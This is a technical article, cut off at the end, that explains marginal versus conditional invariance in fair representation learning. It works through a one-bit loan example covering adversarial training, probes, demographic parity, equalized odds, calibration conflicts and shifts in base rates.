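# Conditional versus marginal invariance in fair representation learning: removing a sensitive attribute overall or only within each class

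## What it means to remove a sensitive attribute from a representation

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that transforms data about people. The new data is meant to hide a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, while remaining useful for prediction. Typical applications are decisions about credit, hiring and medical care. The same techniques are also used outside fairness, where the attribute to remove can be a nuisance such as the lighting of a photograph. Researchers define successful removal in two ways. Marginal invariance requires the new data to have the same distribution in every group. Conditional invariance requires this only within each class, that is, among people who share the same true outcome, such as everyone who would repay a loan.

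### Encoder, representation and head

A lender might use a model to predict whether a loan applicant would repay. The input X holds what the lender knows about the applicant, such as income, employment history and address. The model's encoder g turns X into a vector of numbers Z = g(X), called the representation, and its head h turns Z into a prediction Ŷ = h(Z). The target label Y is the true outcome, here 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default, and A is the sensitive attribute. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual set-up, in which neither g nor h takes A as an input.

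The head has access to X only through Z, so it cannot use anything that Z lacks. This is the reason to work on the representation instead of the final decision. If Z contains no information about A, no head attached later can recover A from it.

The running example is an invented lender with 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in each of two groups. The groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has the positive label.

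| Group | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| A = 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Both | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 45% |

The representation in this example is a single bit, Z. The encoder gives each applicant Z = 0 or Z = 1, and the head approves the loan when Z = 1, so Ŷ = Z. Real representations have dozens or thousands of components, but with one bit we can find every distribution by counting how many applicants in the groups of 600, 400, 300 and 700 receive Z = 1.

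### Why deleting the column is not enough

Fairness through unawareness tries to keep sex or race out of a model by deleting that column from the data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss this approach as ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are other features that can predict the deleted one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a lending example. A bank trains a system on twenty years of data that contain nothing about skin colour, and the system learns that people from a certain postcode often defaulted. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin.

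Deleting the postcode too works against what *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), following earlier work, calls a simple proxy, a single feature linked to the attribute. It does little against a complex proxy, a set of features that reveal the attribute only in combination. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan give the example of browsing histories in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness. A visit to one particular website is almost no help in predicting a person's gender, but a long list of visits can help a good deal.

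Deleting the column for a sensitive attribute A can leave A easy to predict from the remaining features, even when each one alone predicts it only slightly better than chance. Suppose that each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, that the two curves lie a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and that the features are independent within each group. With groups of equal size, the best guess of A from one feature is right about 54% of the time. With 100 features it is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 about 98%. A model that would have used A will therefore tend to use the same information from the remaining columns and end up as nearly the same classifier. Deletion is hardly an option for text and images, which have no column for A.

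### The founding aim and the first adversary

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) started the field by training a new representation instead of choosing which inputs to withhold. The representation had two competing goals: to encode the data as well as possible and to lose any information about group membership. The encoder assigns each person probabilistically to one of a small number of prototypes, which are typical points in the input space, with higher probabilities for nearer prototypes. The training loss penalizes errors in predicting Y, errors in reconstructing X from the prototypes, and the gap between the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to each prototype, summed over all prototypes. When this last term is zero, both groups have the same average probability of being assigned to any given prototype.

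The motive was partly to divide the work between institutions. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party that builds the encoder and a vendor that receives only Z and may train any head on it. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) regard this division of labour as the only advantage still unique to the approach, since better-understood methods exist for anyone who only needs fair decisions from a single model. If they are right, a representation must hide A even from people who try to recover it with tools the encoder's builder did not choose.

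Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the fixed formula for group differences with a second neural network, the adversary, trained to predict A from Z. They took the idea from domain adaptation, which aims to make a model trained on one source of data work on another. They tested the method on census records, predicting an income above $50,000 with gender as A, and on hospital records, predicting readmission with race as A. Across most of the trade-offs they tried, it balanced accuracy and equal rates of positive predictions better than the prototype method did.

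### The adversarial game

Three networks train together: the encoder g, the head h and the adversary, here d. The head has a loss L_Y, which is small when it gives high probability to the true label, and the adversary has a loss L_A, which is small when it gives high probability to the true group. In the form that Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, describe as the dominant approach, the objective is

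min over g and h, max over d: L_Y(h(Z), Y) − λ · L_A(d(Z), A)

Because of the minus sign, maximising over d minimises L_A, so the adversary learns to predict A as accurately as it can. The encoder is trained to increase L_A while keeping L_Y small. The designer chooses a positive coefficient λ, which sets how much accuracy on Y the encoder may lose in order to hide A. Setting λ = 0 would remove the adversary's influence and leave ordinary training on Y.

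A training step runs as follows. A batch of people passes through the encoder, and the resulting Z goes to both the head and the adversary. Each computes its loss and the gradient of that loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. The head and the adversary each move their own weights a small step against their own gradient. The encoder receives both gradients, but with the adversary's reversed. If θ stands for the encoder's weights and η for the step size, the update is

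θ ← θ − η (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ · ∂L_A/∂θ)

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) showed how to get this update from standard software by putting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves Z unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. Edwards and Storkey instead alternated between updating the adversary on one batch and the rest of the model on the next.

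Hiding A is easy if nothing else matters: an encoder that gives everyone the same Z hides it perfectly, and everything else with it. The interesting part is what happens when Z must also predict Y. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, worked out the ideal case, with networks of unlimited capacity and an adversary that always plays its best response. (Their encoder also receives A as an input, which helps it to correct for A.) The encoder then minimises

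H(Y | Z) − λ · H(A | Z)

where H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about one variable that remains once the other is known. If A has nothing to do with Y, as the lighting of a photograph has nothing to do with whose face it shows, both terms can reach their best values together and λ makes no difference. If A and Y are correlated, as in the loan table, the terms compete, and λ decides where the encoder settles.

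In practice, Edwards and Storkey found that an adversary that is too competent leaves the encoder with weak gradients, while one that is too poor gives it uninformative gradients. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below one such as 60%. This sometimes helped, but they offered no guarantee that the procedure converges.

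### What a probe measures

If the adversary ends training at chance level, Z may hold no information about A, or this one network may have failed to learn to predict A because the encoder kept changing. To find out which, researchers freeze the encoder, compute Z for a set of people, train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict A from Z, and test it on people outside its training data.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, using an adversary to remove A, the author's race as inferred from location and wording. Both variables were evenly split, so chance accuracy was 50%. Without an adversary, a probe recovered race with 64.5% accuracy. With one, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, about chance, but a fresh probe with the same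 architecture and data reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. Larger adversaries, heavier adversarial weights and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information about race. Adversarial training therefore does remove information, but the adversary's own accuracy is poor evidence of how much.

A probe's high score on new people shows that at least that much of A is recoverable, but a low score shows only that this probe failed. Xie and colleagues checked their representations with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and found it about as accurate as always guessing the majority group. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets much more thoroughly, using software to pick the best probe from many kinds of model. For methods that add random noise to Z or round it coarsely, the probes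 scored close to chance once the weight on fairness was high. For deterministic methods, including the adversarial one, they stayed well above chance at many or all settings.

They have a theoretical reason for this. If a deterministic network never maps two different inputs to the same Z, then Z keeps all the information in X, including whatever X reveals about A. Training may push the groups close together and make A hard to extract, but someone with a better classifier can still extract it. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) had already raised this concern about downstream users in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*. The argument does not cover every network, because computers round numbers and some common network components merge different inputs. Still, when Cerrato and colleagues tested an adversarial network with such components, it also failed to remove A consistently.

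A high score can also be misleading. If the lender's encoder were perfect, so that Z = Y for every applicant, a probe that guessed A = 0 when Z = 1 and A = 1 when Z = 0 would be right for 600 repayers and 700 defaulters. That is 1,300 of 2,000 people, or 65%, even though Z contains only whether each person would repay. Elazar and Goldberg faced this problem with training data in which they had made 80% of the positive tweets come from men and 80% of the negative ones from women. They therefore trained and tested the probe on balanced data, where knowing the sentiment does not help it guess gender. Parikh and colleagues conclude more generally that the score depends on the evaluation data as well as the model, and that a score above chance does not prove that the model represents group membership as such, or uses it.

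### Independence and four fairness criteria

Probes give estimates of a property that probability theory defines exactly. Z and A are independent if learning a person's group does not change the probabilities of the values of Z:

P(Z = z | A = a) = P(Z = z) for every z and a, written Z ⊥ A

The vertical bar means "given". Y and A are not independent in the loan table, because the probability of repayment is 0.45 overall but 0.60 given A = 0.

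Z and A are conditionally independent given Y if the same holds inside each class separately:

P(Z = z | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z = z | Y = y) for every z, a and y, written Z ⊥ A | Y

Marginal invariance means that the representation Z is independent of the sensitive attribute A overall (Z ⊥ A), while conditional invariance means that they are independent within each class Y (Z ⊥ A | Y). Two variables can be related overall but much less so within groups. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size and reading ability are correlated because both increase with age, but the correlation largely disappears among children of the same age.

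Fairness criteria usually concern the model's output, not Z. Demographic parity requires both groups to receive positive predictions at the same rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). For the lender, this means approving the same share of each group.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, which requires Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. With two outcomes, this means that every group has the same true positive rate (among people who would repay, the share who get the loan) and the same false positive rate (among people who would default, the share who get it). Equal opportunity, from the same paper, requires only equal true positive rates.

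Calibration by group applies to models that output a score R between 0 and 1, before any cut-off turns it into a decision. It requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, so in each group, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay.

For the one-bit lender, the first three criteria differ only in which approval rates they compare. Demographic parity compares the rates among all 1,000 applicants in each group. Equal opportunity compares the rates among repayers, of whom there are 600 in one group and 300 in the other. Equalized odds also compares the rates among defaulters, of whom there are 400 and 700.

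## Marginal invariance: the same distribution in every group

Marginal invariance, Z ⊥ A, has an equivalent form that is easier to use in proofs. For every set S of values that Z can take,

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1)

where ∈ means "lies in". If an encoder falls short of this, the total variation distance measures by how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which here means

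TV = max over S of |P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) − P(Z ∈ S | A = 1)|

TV is 0 under marginal invariance and 1 when Z reveals everyone's group with certainty. For the lender's one-bit representation, it is the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive Z = 1.

### Demographic parity for every head

A head that outputs yes or no approves the values of Z in some set S and refuses the rest. Its approval rate in group a is P(Z ∈ S | A = a), which is the same for both groups under marginal invariance. This holds for any S, even one chosen to discriminate. If the head outputs a risk score instead, the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups. The only condition is that the head does not use A. A bank that kept its own record of applicants' sex could combine it with Z and treat men and women differently.

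Conversely, if every possible head satisfies demographic parity, Z must be marginally invariant, because for any S there is a head that approves exactly S. TV is therefore the largest parity gap any head can produce. A lender that wants parity from one particular head needs only equal approval rates at that head's cut-off.

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, linked this worst case to the task of guessing A. Suppose someone reads Ŷ = 1 as a guess that the person belongs to group 1. Then

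P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = 1 − [P(Ŷ = 0 | A = 1) + P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)]

The bracket is the sum of the guess's error rates on the two groups. Some researchers call this sum the balanced error rate, while McNamara and colleagues use that name for the average of the two rates. The largest possible parity gap is 1 minus the lowest sum that any adversary can reach. With the perfect representation, Z = Y, the best guess misclassifies 40% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, a total of 70%, so no head could produce a gap above 30 points.

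Regulators sometimes compare approval rates as a ratio, as in the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A head that approves 1% of one group and 0.1% of the other has a gap of less than one point but a tenfold ratio. McNamara and colleagues show that a high balanced error rate does not rule this out. Limiting the ratio requires that no value of Z be much more common in one group than in the other.

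### What the adversary measures

Most adversaries minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the adversary gave to the person's true group. The best possible adversary outputs the true probability P(A = 1 | Z = z) for each z, and its loss is then the conditional entropy H(A | Z). The mutual information between Z and A is

I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

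or the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about A. The encoder cannot change H(A), which depends only on the sizes of the groups. An encoder that raises the best adversary's loss therefore lowers I(Z;A) by the same amount. The mutual information is zero exactly when Z is marginally invariant, a fact that Nguyen, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations*, prove with data sources, or domains, in the role of groups.

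A small I(Z;A) can still allow a large parity gap. With two groups of 1,000, H(A) is 1 bit. If Z = Y, then H(A | Z) is about 0.933 bits, so Z holds only 0.067 bits about A, but approving everyone with Z = 1 produces a parity gap of 30 points. McNamara and colleagues show that, for groups of equal size, the gap is at most 1 − 2p, where p is the probability below one half at which a biased coin has entropy H(A | Z). In this example the limit is 30.2 points, just above the actual gap. Even a hundredth of a bit allows a gap of about 12 points, so an adversary's loss must be very close to its maximum to guarantee a small gap.

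The link to mutual information also assumes an optimal adversary. A weaker one has a higher loss, so H(A) minus its loss understates I(Z;A). Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, add that unbounded losses such as cross-entropy may fail to capture some kinds of dependence. This can happen when the encoder moves the groups to where the current adversary is confidently wrong. The loss rises sharply, but a new adversary could recover A by reversing the current one's guesses.

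### Why unequal base rates force errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors of any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Write π₀ and π₁ for the two base rates, q₀ and q₁ for the approval rates, and err₀ and err₁ for the error rates, the shares of each group for whom Ŷ differs from Y. Then

if q₀ = q₁, err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

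The proof begins inside one group. Each wrongly approved person raises the approval rate above the base rate, and each wrongly refused person lowers it. The difference q_a − π_a is therefore the share wrongly approved minus the share wrongly refused. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so

|q_a − π_a| ≤ err_a

If 30% of a group would repay and a predictor approves 56% of the group, the predictor is wrong about at least 26% of the group.

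Now compare the groups. The distance from π₀ to π₁ is no longer than a detour through q₀ and q₁:

|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − π₁|

The first and last terms on the right are at most err₀ and err₁, and demographic parity makes the middle term zero, which completes the proof.

For the lender, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. Using a larger network, adding more data, or giving the predictor A as an input cannot lower this limit, since the proof uses only approval rates and base rates. If Y is independent of A, the limit is zero.

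The limit applies to the sum of the groups' error rates, regardless of the groups' sizes, so overall accuracy can be high even when one group's error rate is also high. If group 1 made up only 5% of applicants and had an error rate of 30%, while group 0 had no errors, the overall error rate would be 1.5%.

Real encoders achieve only approximate invariance. The middle term |q₀ − q₁| is then no longer zero, but it cannot exceed TV, the largest gap that any head can produce. This gives the version for imperfect invariance:

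err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − TV

Each point of remaining difference between the groups lowers the minimum by at most one point. If a designer lets TV rise to 10 points, the lender's minimum falls from 30 to 20. The actual error may not fall, since a representation can differ between groups and still predict badly. In Zhao and Gordon's own test on census data, total error rose as the parity gap shrank, as expected.

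### The loan example

Suppose the lender's encoder starts with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. In group 0, 480 of the 600 repayers and 80 of the 400 defaulters receive Z = 1, for a total of 56% of the group. In group 1, 240 of the 300 repayers and 140 of the 700 defaulters receive Z = 1, for a total of 38%. Each group has an error rate of 20%, and TV is 18 points.

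An encoder can remove the difference by giving Z = 1 to 180 more people in group 1. If the true positive rate there stays at 80%, all 180 must be defaulters. That group's false positive rate then rises from 20% to about 46%, and its error rate from 20% to 38%.

| Encoder | Group 0: repayers and defaulters with Z = 1 | Group 1: repayers and defaulters with Z = 1 | Share with Z = 1 (group 0, group 1) | Error rate (group 0, group 1) |
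|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 480 and 80 | 240 and 140 | 56%, 38% | 20%, 20% |
| Group 1 raised to 56% | 480 and 80 | 240 and 320 | 56%, 56% | 20%, 38% |
| Perfect for group 0 | 600 and 0 | 300 and 300 | 60%, 60% | 0%, 30% |

Lowering the share of group 0 that receives Z = 1 to 38% would also satisfy the requirement. If the group's false positive rate stayed at 20%, only 300 of its 600 repayers would receive Z = 1, and its error rate would rise to 38%.

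In the table's second row, the error rates add up to 58 points, well above the minimum of 30, because the encoder already made mistakes without the invariance constraint. The last row reaches the minimum. Its encoder is perfect for group 0 and so gives Z = 1 to 60% of that group. Group 1 must then have 600 people with Z = 1, but it contains only 300 repayers, so the other 300 must be defaulters. With perfect knowledge of who would repay, an encoder could also reach the minimum at any common rate from 30% to 60%, and the rate would determine how the errors are split between the groups. At 45%, the error rate would be 15% in each group.

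Zhao and Gordon (2022), in an extended version of their paper, construct the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity, whose decisions are partly random. For more than two groups they found no simple formula for the lower limit, but a linear program computes it efficiently. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) characterise the exact minimum error for any number of groups and classes, even when the input does not determine the label. They calculate it by finding the output distribution that all groups can be moved to with the least total change.

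### Matching positives with negatives

Pairing people across the lender's two groups also shows where the errors come from. The groups are the same size, so if Z has the same distribution in both, each person in group 0 can be paired with a different person in group 1 who has the same Z. Group 0 has 600 repayers and group 1 has only 300, so at least 300 pairs must match a repayer from group 0 with a defaulter from group 1. Any head makes the same prediction for both people in such a pair and is wrong about one of them, so it makes at least 300 errors, the same minimum as before.

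The value Z = 1 then means different things in the two groups. With the encoder that is perfect for group 0, everyone with Z = 1 in group 0 would repay, but only half of those with Z = 1 in group 1 would. The head cannot correct for this, because group membership is not one of its inputs.

The encoder has to treat the groups differently to give them the same distribution of Z. When it raises the share of group 1 with Z = 1 to 56%, it assigns Z = 1 to 46% of the defaulters in group 1 but only 20% of those in group 0. Because it does not receive A, it must use features that reveal group membership to decide which defaulters get Z = 1. Parikh and colleagues, following earlier work, warn that marginal invariance can lead a model to treat similar people from different groups differently in this way.

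Such mismatches can still occur when base rates are equal, although marginal invariance no longer requires them. Nguyen and colleagues construct an extreme case with two domains, whose inputs lie on circles of radius 2 and 3. The encoder divides each point by its distance from the centre, which puts both domains uniformly on a circle of radius 1, so marginal invariance holds perfectly. But the two domains have opposite classes at every point on that circle, so a head that classifies the first domain correctly gets every point in the second wrong.

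If half of each group would repay, the lender could do the same by assigning Z = 1 to the repayers in group 0 and the defaulters in group 1. The adversary would be at chance, since it is trained on Z and A but never Y. Only the head's loss L_Y discourages such an encoder, and only if the training data have labels for both groups. In domain adaptation, the second domain often has no labels.

### The case for marginal invariance

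Marginal invariance directly produces demographic parity. Some people want parity because they distrust the labels, which may record past discrimination. They may not regard all the errors in the lower limit as mistakes, since those errors are disagreements with the labels. There is less reason to hope that invariance will also improve predictions. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) proves fundamental limits on these methods when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

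The definition does not mention Y, so an encoder can satisfy it without labels. McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, gives the example of a credit bureau that prepares data for a bank, which may keep its default records secret for commercial reasons. The bureau can still train an encoder that keeps Z close to X while preventing an adversary from guessing A. If the bank's best decision rule changes only gradually with X, a small average distance between X and Z limits how much accuracy the bank loses.

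The guarantee also covers tasks nobody has thought of yet. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) applies the division of labour that Zemel and colleagues imagined to the teams of a single company, which then has to check one encoder instead of every team's model. Each new task still has its own minimum error, set by the difference in base rates. The same representation might reduce accuracy slightly when predicting who will open an account and greatly when predicting who will default.

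This protection can disadvantage an honest later user, because the best balance of accuracy and fairness available from X may be out of reach from Z. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, call this loss the cost of mistrust. There is no loss if the encoder merges only people whom the best decision rule would have treated alike. For a single known task, the encoder can avoid any extra loss. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) constructs randomised representations that are as accurate as the best classifier satisfying parity. The simplest way is to let Z be that classifier's decision, but then Z is of little use for other tasks.

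The guarantee also holds only for a particular population. Suppose the base rate in group 1 later rises from 30% to 50%. If the encoder that gave Z = 1 to 56% of both groups still treats repayers and defaulters as before, it now gives Z = 1 to about 63% of group 1, and parity no longer holds. Parikh and colleagues prove that a change in base rates can break marginal invariance even when nothing else about the people in each class has changed.

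Marginal invariance is most attractive when base rates are equal. A perfect representation, Z = Y, then satisfies it, and the lower bound on error is zero. Zhao and Gordon also show that if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar and the labels contain little noise, bringing the groups' distributions together keeps their error rates close. Accuracy can still suffer, however. Suppose that half of each group would repay, but the lender has long credit histories for group 0 and almost none for group 1. An accurate risk score would be spread out in group 0 and bunched near 50% in group 1. To give both groups the same distribution, the encoder must discard some of the information about group 0 or spread out group 1 using features unrelated to repayment.

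## Conditional invariance: the same distribution within each class

Conditional invariance, Z ⊥ A | Y, compares repayers only with repayers and defaulters only with defaulters. For every set S of values that Z can take, it requires

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1, Y = 1)

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0, Y = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1, Y = 0)

With more than two classes, each class has its own equation. These equations don't restrict how repayers compare with defaulters, so Z can still separate the classes. But enforcing conditional invariance requires labels from both groups, because the definition contains Y. A credit bureau with no records of who defaulted could train for marginal invariance but not for conditional invariance.

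The lender's starting encoder from the previous section satisfies both equations, since it gives Z = 1 to 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. Group 0 makes up 480 of the 720 repayers with Z = 1 and 120 of the 180 with Z = 0, which is two-thirds in both cases. Anyone who already knows that an applicant would repay therefore learns nothing more about the applicant's group from Z. The same is true for defaulters, where group 0 makes up 36% at either value of Z.

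An encoder's departure from conditional invariance can be measured by the total variation distance between the groups within each class, written TV₁ for people with Y = 1 and TV₀ for people with Y = 0. The conditional mutual information I(Z;A | Y) combines the classes into a single measure. It is the average amount of information about A in Z within a class, in bits, weighted by class size, and it is zero exactly when conditional invariance holds.

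### Equalized odds for every head

A head that approves everyone whose Z is in S has a true positive rate of P(Z ∈ S | Y = 1, A = a) in group a and a false positive rate of P(Z ∈ S | Y = 0, A = a). Conditional invariance makes both rates the same in the two groups for any S. Every head that does not use A therefore satisfies equalized odds, as Zhao and colleagues and Parikh and colleagues prove. Enforcing only the equation for Y = 1 gives every such head equal true positive rates, so it satisfies equal opportunity.

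The converse also holds, by the same argument as for parity. TV₁ is the largest gap in true positive rates that any head can produce, and TV₀ is the largest gap in false positive rates. A lender that cares about a single decision again needs equal rates at only one cut-off.

The perfect representation, Z = Y, satisfies conditional invariance at any base rates, because all repayers have Z = 1 and all defaulters have Z = 0 in both groups. This is the main advantage over marginal invariance. The lower limit from the previous section, err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − TV, still holds, but conditional invariance allows a larger TV, so the limit no longer makes errors unavoidable. With Z = Y, TV is 30 points and the limit is zero. For the starting encoder, the limit is 12 points, and the two error rates add up to 40 points because of uncertainty about who will repay.

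Zhao and colleagues also show that, under equalized odds, the two groups' error rates add up to at most twice the sum of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, or 1 − TPR). Each group's error rate is an average of those two rates, weighted by the shares of defaulters and repayers in the group, so a head with low error rates in both classes also has a low error rate in each group.

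### What the representation still reveals

Conditional invariance does not hide A completely when base rates differ. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, which are now the same in both groups. The approval rate in group a is

q_a = π_a · TPR + (1 − π_a) · FPR = FPR + π_a · (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting one group from the other removes the FPR term and leaves the parity gap:

|q₀ − q₁| = |π₀ − π₁| · |TPR − FPR|

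For the lender, the gap is 30 points times 0.6, or 18 points, which matches the difference between the approval rates of 56% and 38%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates. A better head produces a larger gap, up to 30 points for a perfect one.

The best way to guess an applicant's group from the starting encoder's Z is to guess group 0 when Z = 1 and group 1 when Z = 0. This is correct for 560 + 620 = 1,180 of the 2,000 applicants, or 59%. With any conditionally invariant representation of these applicants, the best guess is correct for at most 65% of them, which is the accuracy when Z = Y.

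The same limit can be put in terms of information. The total that Z and Y together hold about A can be counted in two orders, starting with Z or starting with Y:

I(Z;A) + I(Y;A | Z) = I(Y;A) + I(Z;A | Y)

Since I(Y;A | Z) cannot be negative,

I(Z;A) ≤ I(Y;A) + I(Z;A | Y)

The term I(Y;A) is a property of the population that no encoder can change, and for the loan applicants it is about 0.067 bits. Under conditional invariance the last term is zero, so Z may leak at most that amount, and the starting encoder leaks about 0.024 bits. A probe trained on all applicants would detect this leak but would not show whether conditional invariance permits it. Checking that requires a probe trained and tested within one class, where any accuracy above that of always guessing the larger group is a violation.

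Real encoders satisfy the condition only roughly. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, split the difference between the groups' distributions into three parts, an identity that holds for any representation:

(difference between groups) = π₀ · (difference among repayers) + (1 − π₀) · (difference among defaulters) + (π₀ − π₁) · (signal)

The signal is the difference between the distributions of repayers and defaulters in group 1, which is what makes Z useful. Conditional invariance sets the two within-class differences to zero and leaves the last part alone. For a yes-or-no decision, the identity implies that in each group

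|TPR − FPR| ≤ (parity gap + larger within-class gap) / |π₀ − π₁|

where the larger within-class gap is the bigger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The starting encoder sits exactly on this limit, with 18 / 30 = 0.6. A designer who wanted a smaller parity gap without giving up equalized odds could replace Z with a constant for a random half of applicants. That would halve the parity gap to 9 points and TPR − FPR to 0.3. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no cleverer method gets a better rate of exchange.

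### Equal error rates within classes, unequal accuracy overall

The starting encoder has an error rate of 20% in both groups, but conditional invariance does not ensure this. If FNR is the false negative rate, a group's overall error rate is

err_a = π_a · FNR + (1 − π_a) · FPR

and so, as Zhao and colleagues show, the gap between the groups is

|err₀ − err₁| = |π₀ − π₁| · |FPR − FNR|

The two groups had equal error rates in the example only because FPR and FNR were both 20%. Suppose the representation were a finer score and a cautious lender set a high cut-off, approving 50% of repayers and 5% of defaulters in each group. In group 0 it would refuse 300 repayers and approve 20 defaulters, an error rate of 32%. In group 1 it would refuse 150 repayers and approve 35 defaulters, an error rate of 18.5%. Group 0 has the higher error rate because it has more repayers, and this lender misjudges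 repayers more often than defaulters.

When equalized odds holds only approximately, Zhao and colleagues bound the error gap by |π₀ − π₁| · (FPR + FNR) plus twice the larger within-class gap, with FPR and FNR now measured over both groups together. So a head with low error rates in both classes will have similar accuracy in both groups if the encoder has removed most of the within-class dependence.

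### The conflict with calibration

In group 0, 480 of the 560 applicants with Z = 1 would repay, or 86%. In group 1, 240 of 380 would, or 63%. The rates differ even though both groups share the same encoder, because the groups start from different odds. The prior odds of repayment are 600 to 400 in group 0 and 300 to 700 in group 1. Observing Z = 1 multiplies the odds by TPR / FPR = 4 in both groups, which gives 6 to 1 in group 0 and 12 to 7 in group 1.

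A head that does not use A must predict the same repayment probability for every applicant with Z = 1. If it predicts the overall repayment rate among these applicants, 77%, the prediction is too low for group 0 and too high for group 1. For Z = 0 it would predict 17%, when the true rates are 27% for group 0 and 10% for group 1.

Richer representations have the same problem. Let R be any score that a head computes from a conditionally invariant Z, and suppose that a score of r means the same chance of repayment, f(r), in both groups. The average of f(R) in group a must then equal the base rate π_a. Let m₁ be the average of f(R) among repayers and m₀ the average among defaulters. Conditional invariance makes these averages the same in both groups, so

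π_a = π_a · m₁ + (1 − π_a) · m₀

Subtracting the equation for group 1 from the one for group 0 gives π₀ − π₁ = (π₀ − π₁)(m₁ − m₀). If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Since f(R) is a probability, m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, so the score identifies every repayer and defaulter without error. This argument comes from Matsui Smola and Smola. Calibration by group is the case f(r) = r, for which they recover a 2017 theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. When base rates differ, any imperfect score built on a conditionally invariant representation therefore fails calibration by group.

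The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both claims can be true of the same score. A score based on a conditionally invariant representation would remove the disparity ProPublica found, but defendants with the same score would no longer reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

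The theorem concerns the whole distribution of the score. Parikh and colleagues point out that calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates when they are converted into decisions at suitable cut-offs. A lender that wants both calibrated scores and equalized odds in its final decisions may therefore do better to leave the representation unchanged and adjust the cut-offs.

### When base rates change

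Suppose a recession or a new diagnostic rule changes how common the positive label is in each group, but the features of people with the same label in each group have the same distribution as before. Then P(Y | A) changes but P(X | Y, A) does not. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give the example of a hospital that trains a model on 2019 data and still uses it in 2023, after a disease has become more common in one group.

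Conditional invariance still holds after such a change. The encoder is fixed, so Z = g(X) has the same distribution as before among people with a given Y and A. If that distribution was the same for both groups in each class, it still is. Parikh and colleagues prove this for representations, and Asiaee and Aryan give the matching result for equalized odds.

Marginal invariance can break, as in the previous section's example, because it depends on the mixture of classes:

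P(Z ∈ S | A = a) = π_a · P(Z ∈ S | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − π_a) · P(Z ∈ S | Y = 0, A = a)

When π_a changes, the two probabilities on the right stay fixed but their weights change. The share of group a with Z in S therefore changes by the change in π_a times TPR_a − FPR_a, where the subscripts allow the rates to differ between groups. If the two groups' shares were equal before, they stay equal only if this product is the same for both groups. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that a useful classifier can keep demographic parity only by coincidence. In the example where the base rate in group 1 rose from 30% to 50%, parity would have survived only if the base rate in group 0 had also risen by about 11 points.

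For the starting encoder, the same rise in group 1 gives:

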